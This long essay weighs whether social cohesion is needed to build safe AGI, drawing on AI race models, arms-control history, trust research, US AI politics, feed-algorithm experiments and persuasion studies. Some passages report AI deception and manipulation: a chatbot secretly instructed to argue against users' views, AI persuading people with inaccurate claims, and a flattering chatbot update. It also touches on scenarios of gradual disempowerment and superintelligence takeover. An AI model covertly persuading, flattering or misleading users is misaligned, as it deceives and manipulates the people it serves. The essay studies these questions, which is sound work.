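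The model leaves out some important possibilities. It assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so the teams can't agree to stop. It also assumes that every team understands the danger perfectly, whereas real developers disagree about it. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider enmity above 1, which would describe people who prefer a disaster to their rivals' success.

### More teams and more information

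Extra competitors make the race much more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, and *e* still at 0.3, the safety level falls to 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 and the chance of disaster rises from 17% to 67%. If good relations between two leading companies encourage three more to join the race, the risk of disaster could therefore rise.

Adding teams always increases the danger when teams know every team's capability or know no team's capability, not even their own. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

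More surprisingly, information also makes the race more dangerous. The following are the chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 0.5:

| What each team knows | Low enmity (*e* = 0.3) | High enmity (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 75% |
| Its own capability | 74% | 83% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 48% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to skimp on safety too. Low enmity helps in every case, but far less when teams know only their own capability. Real AI companies publish test scores and release models every few months, so they know a good deal about their own and each other's progress.

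This seems to count against openness, but teams in the model can't make agreements, which are the main reason to want openness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

### How much trust is enough?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make competing companies cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They consider two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or not. A company gets A if both are responsible, B if only it is, C if only the other one is, and D if neither is. If it thinks the other will be responsible with probability *p*, it does better by being responsible when

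pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D.

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely if the companies trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from cooperating (a higher A), lose less if the other side cheats (a higher B), gain less from cheating (a lower C), or suffer more if everyone cheats (a lower D). Enmity makes cooperation harder by lowering B, because a company that hates its rival loses more if the rival gets ahead.

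Trust in this sense is only a prediction about what the other company will do. A company could trust a competitor it despises, perhaps because it knows the competitor fears a lawsuit. Askell and colleagues also point out that trust and incentives affect each other. If a new law makes cheating less profitable for my rival, I can expect less cheating and have more reason to cooperate.

The payoffs in a 2026 study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), can show how much trust a company would need. Two players who are always careful get 59 each. A careless player gets 121.6 against a careful one, who gets only 5.4, and two careless players get 68 each. But a careless player also has a probability *r* of losing everything. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the trust that a player needs before being careful pays:

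| Chance that carelessness ends in disaster (*r*) | Trust needed (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 90% | 3% |

So a player who is nearly sure that carelessness will be ruinous barely needs to trust anyone, while even complete trust won't restrain a player who puts the chance of ruin at 50%. Shared fear can therefore replace a lot of trust. But this depends on how dangerous each player believes carelessness is. If one company puts the danger at 90% and the other at 20%, the second will cut corners, and the first may expect it to.

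In this game the disaster hits only the careless player, but an AGI disaster would probably hit careful companies too, so a company could not protect itself just by being careful itself.

Participants made more unsafe choices when they fell behind. They could do this without disliking their opponents, which suggests that goodwill between companies may not last once one is losing.

Faster progress in safety research may help rivals hold back, but it does not guarantee that they will. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Both racing and holding back can be stable, depending on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. Holding back is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster or the firms are more patient. But racing can remain stable even when safety research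 progresses at almost the maximum speed of AI development.

Other industries rarely depend on goodwill between competitors. Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't race each other to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe products expensive. They also compare self-regulation in two American industries. The nuclear power industry's scheme had a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator could monitor it and impose real penalties.

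### Two agreements between people who distrusted each other

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" four years earlier, and the two countries had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

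They relied on inspection instead of trust. Each side handed over lists of its missiles and their locations, and the other side's inspectors visited the bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other country. Shared danger helped too, since some of these missiles could reach their targets within about ten minutes, leaving leaders almost no time to check a false alarm. Both sides kept long-range missiles, submarines and bombers, so neither had to give up its ability to destroy the other.

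The treaty is an imperfect example of cooperation between enemies. Relations were already improving under Mikhail Gorbachev, so some trust may have existed before it was signed. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, was much less effective. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. This is good reason to think that inspections, more than signatures, explain what happened to the missiles.

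The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has now joined it, including many that are bitter enemies, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Governments signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

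Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals at a tolerable cost, and some of the biggest CFC producers expected to sell the replacements. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries for the extra cost of switching, and China and India then joined.

A made-up example shows why payments can replace concern for others. Suppose a country would lose $100 million by giving up CFCs and gain $60 million from a healthier ozone layer, while other countries would gain $300 million. Out of pure self-interest it refuses. If it gave other countries' gains a weight of *a*, it would agree when

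60 + 300a > 100, which means a > 0.13.

But the other countries could instead pay it $50 million. It would then agree even if it didn't care about them, and they would still be $250 million better off.

Cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. Other countries didn't have to rely on China's reports, because instruments outside China could measure the gas in the air.

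### Which of these substitutes does AI have?

| Substitute for trust | INF Treaty | Montreal Protocol | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Visits to bases and factories | National reports and measurements of the air | Large data centres are hard to hide, but copies of a model are easy to hide |
| Belief in a shared danger | Strong | Fairly strong in 1987, and stronger soon afterwards | Disputed |
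| Payments | None | A fund for poorer countries | No comparable fund |
| Cheap substitutes | Other nuclear weapons | Replacement chemicals | Narrow AI, for some purposes |

The last row may be the biggest obstacle. Countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, but giving up AGI might mean losing most of what people hope to get from it. Narrow AI could provide some of this, such as help with designing medicines, but it won't satisfy a company that plans to automate most work. The reward for cheating is also much larger, because secretly building AGI might give a country a permanent military advantage, whereas the gain from secretly making CFCs was slightly cheaper foam.

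*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions. It rates AI as less favourable to control on most of them, and cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded their drone use despite international talks on governing such weapons. The ratings are one person's qualitative judgement. A war is also an extreme case, since countries already fighting have little reason to hold back.

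*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It models states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Their choice depends partly on how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner would gain and how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be. If governments came to believe that it would probably destroy the winner too, they would have the same kind of reason to stop as the players in the game at *r* = 90%.

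Rivals might also start with easier agreements. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on a 2018 workshop, recommends cooperating early on concrete issues with lower stakes, to create precedents and infrastructure for later. Ozone diplomacy followed this pattern. A 1985 convention that required little more than research and the exchange of information came before the Montreal Protocol. But building up to a strong agreement takes years, and AI may not leave that much time.

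Countries that deeply distrusted each other have restrained dangerous technologies, which weakens the claim that safe AGI requires cohesion between rivals. But this history gives much less reason to think that today's rivals will restrain AGI, because someone would first have to build an inspection system that both sides accept.

### Did trusting countries control COVID-19 better?

Treaties also depend on governments passing domestic laws and people obeying them. The pandemic was a test of whether trust helps with this. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2022) compared infection rates in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021.

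The researchers adjusted each country's infection rate for national income and for things its government could hardly change, such as population density, altitude and the seasons. They then tested 28 possible explanations for the remaining differences, one at a time. Because one in twenty useless explanations would pass the usual statistical test by luck, they used a much stricter threshold of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

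Countries where people trusted their government, or each other, had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimate what would have happened if every country had had at least as much trust as Denmark, which was at about the 75th percentile, and if trust really caused the difference:

| Kind of trust | Fewer infections worldwide | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 12.9% | 5.7–17.8% |
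| Trust in other people | 40.3% | 24.3–51.4% |

These two figures can't be added, because they come from separate analyses and countries with one kind of trust often have the other.

Official measures of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic did not predict infections, so counting a country's plans and agencies may be a poor way to judge its readiness for AGI. Trust was also limited as a predictor. It had no significant link with the share of infected people who died, which depended mostly on age.

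The correlation may exaggerate what trust can do. Low trust in other people was closely associated with income inequality and government corruption, and the study tested each explanation by itself, so it did not separate their effects. If corrupt officials both make people distrustful and mismanage epidemics, a campaign to increase trust between people would achieve much less than 40%. The background factors also left most of the variation in infections unexplained. China had one of the lowest estimated infection rates, about 1 per 1,000 people, and relied on severe compulsion.

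The effect of trust is also hard to measure. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries where people trusted health workers had more complete COVID-19 data. Countries with less trust may therefore have missed more infections, which would make trust look less useful than it was. Bollyky and colleagues used estimates that tried to correct for missing cases, but those corrections depended on models.

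*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found a similar pattern within one country, with lower COVID-19 mortality where average trust was higher. Its trust data came from surveys done between 2002 and 2018, before the pandemic, so the deaths can't have caused the distrust. Inequality could still explain part of the result, and the study suggests that inequality may have interacted with people's refusal to follow health measures.

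Even if trust did reduce infections a lot, it might do less to control AGI. A lockdown fails if millions of people ignore it, but a limit on training the most powerful models would have to bind only the few organizations that can afford to train them, and inspectors could visit every one. The public would matter mainly as voters, who can demand such a limit or refuse to support it.

### Americans want AI rules, but Congress has passed few

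Americans in both parties seem to want limits on AI. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Later that year, Pew Research Center found that almost exactly half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

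Congress has done much less than one might expect from these numbers. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires websites to remove them. Only two members of the House voted against it. Members have since proposed bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but by early December 2026 none had become law.

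In surveys, large majorities of both parties want rules for AI, so public disagreement is a poor explanation for this gap. But people who agree that AI needs rules may still disagree about who should write them and what they should forbid. Voters may also care more about prices or immigration, in which case a politician can ignore their views on AI without losing many votes.

Distrust between the parties could still matter. In Pew's 2025 results, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, so the gap may have been mostly about who would do the regulating. The gap would reflect *affective polarization* if people opposed a regulator they would otherwise want because the other party would control it. A new administration can also undo its predecessor's rules, as Donald Trump did when he revoked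 Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

Both Democratic and Republican states have passed AI laws. California, where Democrats control the legislature, passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Texas, where Republicans are in control, passed a different AI law the same year. Passing a law is harder in Congress, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and therefore some support from both parties. Division among politicians probably helps explain this difficulty, even if division among voters does not.

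But senators from both parties can agree about AI when they want to. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

Lobbying explains more. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and benefit 250 million adults by $100 each. The public would gain $25 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. Yet each company could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly any citizen would spend an afternoon defending it for $100. This would be true even if everybody trusted each other. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, with more than $100 million.

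Rivalry with China gives politicians another reason to hesitate, which they may sincerely believe. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Blocking a powerful new model might slow American companies in a race with China, but removing fake intimate images wouldn't. The laws Congress has and hasn't passed fit this explanation well.

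They fit the lobbying explanation equally well, because rules that slow development also cost companies the most. Companies can also cite China when they lobby, which makes the effects of lobbying and rivalry hard to separate. Rivalry would be the better explanation if Congress rejected limits on powerful models but passed proposals that are expensive for companies and irrelevant to the race, such as compensation for people whose work developers use in training. On the present evidence, both lobbying and rivalry seem more important than division among the public, and distrust between the parties makes it easier for either lobbying or rivalry to block a bill.

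### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Emmanuel Macron organized. In the text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers promise to build ways to shut their models down, including during training and internal use. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

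OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral compete with one another, but all signed Macron's Paris Call. Its promises are cautious, since developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they will presumably have a large say in when it is appropriate. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the Call sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

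The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which could explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

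The Dutch text and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits it. None of the three texts sets up inspections like those that enforced the INF Treaty.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Countries' decisions to sign have not strictly followed alliances. At the February 2025 summit, China signed the vaguer statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain then appeared on the Dutch list in 2026.

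In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes more precautions is less likely to finish first. Companies that keep a safety agreement may therefore lose ground to those that never signed it. The Montreal Protocol protected its early members from a similar problem. It could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, and members then restricted trade with non-members. The Paris Call has no such threshold and no penalty for staying out, so Google and Meta, which haven't joined, can compete with its members without making the same promises.

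## Does AI itself weaken cohesion?

If Kamyshev is right that AI divides people, a society that needs cohesion to build safe AGI may lose that cohesion before it succeeds. His feedback loop requires AI to divide the public, and the divided public to produce developers who choose worse objectives for the next AI. The histories of Facebook and OpenAI only modestly supported the second step, because money and haste explained most of what went wrong. The first step is easier to test, since researchers can change what people see on a screen for a few weeks and then ask how they feel about their opponents.

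### What feeds promote

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users in February 2023 with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users judged all the posts, shuffled together. The posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more hostility between the political sides, by 0.24 standard deviations, which is enough to move a post from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also left users feeling worse about the other side.

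Users did not want the political posts that the algorithm picked, and rated them below the newest ones. But when Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same posts by what each user wanted to see, attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, mostly because posts from the other side disappeared, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that gave people what they asked for might be more pleasant to read without making them fairer to their opponents.

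Newer work suggests how an algorithm can end up promoting things its users dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (a correlation of 0.30). But the algorithm tended to promote values that ran against the users' own (a correlation of −0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans. It promoted posts about tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and being dependable.

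Replies may be the reason. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores

0.20 + 27 × 0.005 ≈ 0.34.

A political post that infuriates them, with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scores

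0.05 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.59,

so it goes higher in the feed. If they do reply, the algorithm learns to show them more of the same. Epstein and colleagues found that people's replies matched their values less well than their likes did, which fits this account, but only 149 participants supplied the data on behaviour and nobody has yet tested the loop by experiment.

None of this shows that feeds make people more hostile in any lasting way. Measuring what an algorithm promotes doesn't show how its users' feelings change, which needs a separate study. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after each post, and they say the lasting effect is unclear. People may calm down within the hour, or they may have made up their minds about the other party years ago.

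### What happens when researchers change the feed

Meta worked with academics on several experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one that studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For some users, the researchers cut the share of content from friends, pages and groups with the same politics to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization (dislike of people because they support the other side).

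Another team gave Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

These results are slightly less reassuring than they seem. Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and posts from like-minded friends aren't necessarily hostile to anyone.

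Switching off a feed algorithm may also not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks of 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. Users who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change their views. But those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

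The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization. However, the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, so the two sides may have moved further apart on policy without disliking each other more.

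Experiments that directly target hostile posts do change how people feel about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. After three ordinary days, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and added such posts to other people's feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw 91% fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than people whose feeds stayed the same, and those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and the increase in warmth could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

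Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. They followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election, and compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, including one that added news from credible outlets and another that promoted compassionate posts and demoted insults. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees.

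Trust in other people, which is part of cohesion, also rose by 1.7 points out of 100. But the new rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on support for political violence. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, so one of them might have been statistically significant by chance. I still take the drop in polarization seriously, because the estimated effect was in the same direction for all five rankings and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

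The change barely affected how much time people spent on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues' results give some support to Kamyshev's view that it would be trivial to build something slightly better than Twitter's ranking. They also weaken his case for despair, because a company that can make its feed less divisive while losing almost no user time may well do it if regulators or users push for it.

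All these effects are small compared with the overall rise in polarization. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap in Americans' warmth towards the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or 24 degrees in all. Their new rankings reversed about 6% of that increase. Much of the increase came before Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, so the algorithm can't have caused that part.

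However, Stray and colleagues, like Milli and colleagues, point out that experiments on individual users cannot measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Politicians and journalists write for the algorithm, as the Polish party did when it made its posts more negative after Facebook's 2018 change. Over the years this could make public conversation nastier for everyone, including the control group. The extensions also worked only on computers, though most people use social media on their phones. So the true effect of feeds is probably larger than these experiments found, but nobody knows by how much.

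### Chatbots that argue

Feeds only select from what people have written, whereas a chatbot can argue with each user individually. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. They compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four former world champions. On questions of British policy, the AI moved people's agreement by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 8 for the debaters. It also raised the average charity donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

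The AI won mainly by saying more, making about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

However, most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

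People in these experiments had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour discussing politics, which few people ask a chatbot to do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. In that study, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

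| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. Passing remarks about basic income had little effect. People whose conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but did not change their minds more. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

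A company that wanted to move public opinion would therefore have to argue openly, and it would need an audience. Suppose one voter in twenty had an open conversation like the one Velez and colleagues tested, and every conversation pushed in the same direction. Average opinion would move by 0.05 × 21, or about one point. If the effect faded as quickly as Hackenburg and colleagues found, less than a fifth of a point would remain some months later. That could still decide a very close election if the timing was right.

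A chatbot can also persuade people without dividing them. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so if it had worked well, supporters and opponents of basic income would have moved closer together. A chatbot that agrees with everybody, as OpenAI's flattering update did, or one that each political side builds for its own supporters, is more worrying for cohesion, but neither experiment tested these kinds of chatbot.

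### Companions and loneliness

Chatbots could also weaken cohesion by replacing friends, since a sense of belonging helps hold a group together. One way to look for this effect is to check whether people who use AI for company are lonelier than those who don't.

Even if they were, it would not show that AI had made them lonely, because lonely people have more reason to look for company. Suppose AI companions have no effect on anyone, and 20% of young people are lonely. If half of the lonely ones use a companion and 29% of the others do, about a third of young people will use one. Users will then be twice as likely to be lonely as non-users (30% compared with 15%).

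It is also possible that companions help some people and harm others, which a single survey would hide. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give a random half of volunteers free access to a companion and compare the two groups' loneliness and friendships a year later.

### Kamyshev's own test

In 2022, Kamyshev proposed using life expectancy to judge whether technology was making life better. He argued that economic output was a poor guide because it counts money spent on scams and junk, and that life expectancy was harder to fake. American life expectancy had just fallen sharply, and he thought it might not rise again for decades. He wrote that its course over the next couple of years would be a significant sign of whether social decline was outpacing technology.

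It rose straight away. These are the official figures from the National Center for Health Statistics:

| Year | US life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 78.8 |
| 2021 | 76.4 |
| 2022 | 77.5 |
| 2023 | 78.4 |
| 2024 | 79.0 |

Life expectancy in 2024 was the highest the country had ever recorded. Kamyshev gave about a 3% chance that it would drop to 65 by 2033, which would be a fall of 14 years over a nine-year period.

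His forecast did badly by the test he chose, but that was never a very good test of cohesion. By his own count, COVID-19 caused about three-quarters of the extra deaths in 2021, so life expectancy was likely to recover as the pandemic faded, whatever was happening to trust. Drug overdoses are more relevant, because he expected online hostility and loneliness to drive people to drugs. Overdose deaths fell from about 105,000 in 2023 to about 79,000 in 2024, while AI was spreading quickly. Better treatment or changes in the drug supply may explain the fall, so it doesn't show that cohesion improved.

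Kamyshev also hedged by writing that life expectancy is at least not rising as much as it would if people controlled these algorithms. That could be true, but no official figure could be evidence against it, because nobody can observe how long Americans would live if people did control them.

### AI that helps people decide together

AI might also strengthen cohesion. The essay *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* observes that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy themselves anyway, it will be because they were bad at acting together, running institutions or working out what was true. AI could make them much better at all of these, and past some threshold a society would be able to deal with new dangers as they came up. The essay suggests that reaching this threshold might deserve higher priority than technical alignment, because a society that coordinated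 well enough could put off building dangerous AI for as long as it needed to.

This reverses Kamyshev's loop, since better coordination would lead to better AI, which would improve coordination further. There is a little evidence that the first steps are possible. The Habermas machine left small groups less divided, and Stray and colleagues' rankings raised trust. But these effects come from experiments and depend on somebody choosing to use the tools.

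The essay acknowledges that governments may not adopt the tools where they matter most, such as in international negotiations. It also acknowledges that some disagreements are real and would remain after any amount of discussion. For example, a person with a dying relative might prefer to gamble on fast AI progress because it could bring a cure in time, and better reasoning would not necessarily change their mind.

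One reader also objected that someone in 1980 who heard about the internet would have expected it to transform how well people coordinate, but it has made coordination both better and worse. The author replied that AI may be easier to steer, because few companies control it and their leaders are more worried about causing a catastrophe than the heads of social media companies were. I am not sure that worry is enough, because Mark Zuckerberg wanted a healthier Facebook and still hesitated when that threatened his metric.

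Another reader asked what would stop the tools from producing a few factions that were peaceful and well organized internally but hostile to one another. Clubs in interwar Germany are a precedent. A tool that helps any group agree will help a party or a company as easily as a whole country, so it matters a great deal who is in the group.

### How strong is the loop?

A feedback loop only runs away if each round is at least as large as the one before. Suppose an extra unit of division leads developers to build worse AI, which then adds *k* units of division. The next round adds k², and so on, so the total is

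1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.5, the loop doubles the original damage. If *k* is 0.1, it adds only about 11%. At 1 or above, there is no limit.

*k* is the product of the two links. Nobody has measured either on a common scale, but both look weak. If a unit of division made developers' objectives worse by 0.3 units, and each unit of that added 0.2 units of division, *k* would be only 0.06. Even if the experiments understate the effect of feeds by a factor of five, *k* would be 0.3, and the loop would make things about 43% worse and then level off. These numbers are guesses, but they show that both links would have to be much stronger to make collapse inevitable, as Kamyshev believes it is.

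Even without a loop, AI could do serious damage if many small harms add up over time. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this *accumulative* risk, in contrast to the *decisive* risk of a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. In her account, manipulation, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption make one another worse and gradually weaken a society, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Small effects like those in the feed experiments would matter more in such a society. But her account describes a scenario and gives no way to measure how close any country is to collapse.

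*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes another slow route to harm. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, they need people less, and each has a reason to replace people with AI because its competitors will. People could lose their influence this way even if every AI did what its operator asked. More cohesion might help people notice in time and resist together, but this could happen even in a society where people like and trust one another.

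## What a united society would still need

Even if everyone in a society trusted each other and agreed on what AI should do, Ted's hiring program would still have learned the racial bias he tried to keep out. Kamyshev never claimed that cohesion would be enough. His posts also call for an account of which changes to people are acceptable, a way to compare two objectives, decision theory that withstands manipulation, and prices for social harms. Other writers add institutions, such as outside evaluators and a way to shut AI down. Cohesion might replace some of these, make others easier to get, and not help with the rest.

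### Which changes to people are acceptable?

AI systems change the people who use them, for example by teaching children mathematics or by showing adults a feed that makes them angrier. Kamyshev asks which changes an AI may make without a person's consent. He thinks a fully general answer would require a formal specification of what a human being is or ought to be.

Kamyshev illustrates the difficulty with gut bacteria, which influence what people want to eat. It is unclear whether a craving that comes from bacteria belongs to the person. He thinks it is even harder to tell which ideas are good for the people who hold them and which are more like parasites.

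Asking people whether they want a change doesn't settle the matter, because the change may alter their answer. Someone who spends ten minutes a day with a companion app might be horrified at the thought of spending five hours, but a year later might be doing so and be glad. A society that agreed to respect everyone's wishes would still have to choose between the earlier wishes and the later ones.

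Slow changes are especially hard to judge. Suppose people accept any update that moves their values by no more than one point on a 100-point scale. Sixty such updates could leave them with values they would have rejected at the start. Unity might make this drift harder to see. In a divided society, people who use different systems might notice each other changing, but if everyone uses the same assistant and drifts together, nobody still holds the old values for comparison.

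Kamyshev probably asks for too much, since doctors can test whether a drug does more harm than good without a formal definition of a human being. He also observes that people who lose access to a manipulative AI may later decide they were wrong to want it. Researchers could use this by taking a random half of a system's users off it for two months, then asking whether they want to go back.

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned manipulative AI techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, but regulators and courts still have to decide what counts as harmful. A united society would also have to work this out, though it would then find the answer easier to apply.

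### How far apart are two objectives?

Kamyshev says search engines are closer than feeds to what is good for people, though not perfectly aligned with it, and complains that nobody can say precisely what "closer" means. Researchers had published a partial answer two years before he wrote.

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding it according to a *reward function*, which gives a number to each possible outcome. When developers learn this function from preference data, they can check how good it is by training an AI on it and watching what the AI does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this test can mislead. Suppose a user likes A best, then B, then C, but the AI has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. The AI passes the test because it goes to A. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least favorite.

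Subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't work either. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the scores without changing the behaviour, and if all the scores are tiny, an objective and its exact opposite look nearly identical.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any rewards that cancel out over time. For example, a developer may give a robot points for moving towards a door and take them back when it moves away, which does not change the best route. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores, and the distance is

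√((1 − ρ) / 2).

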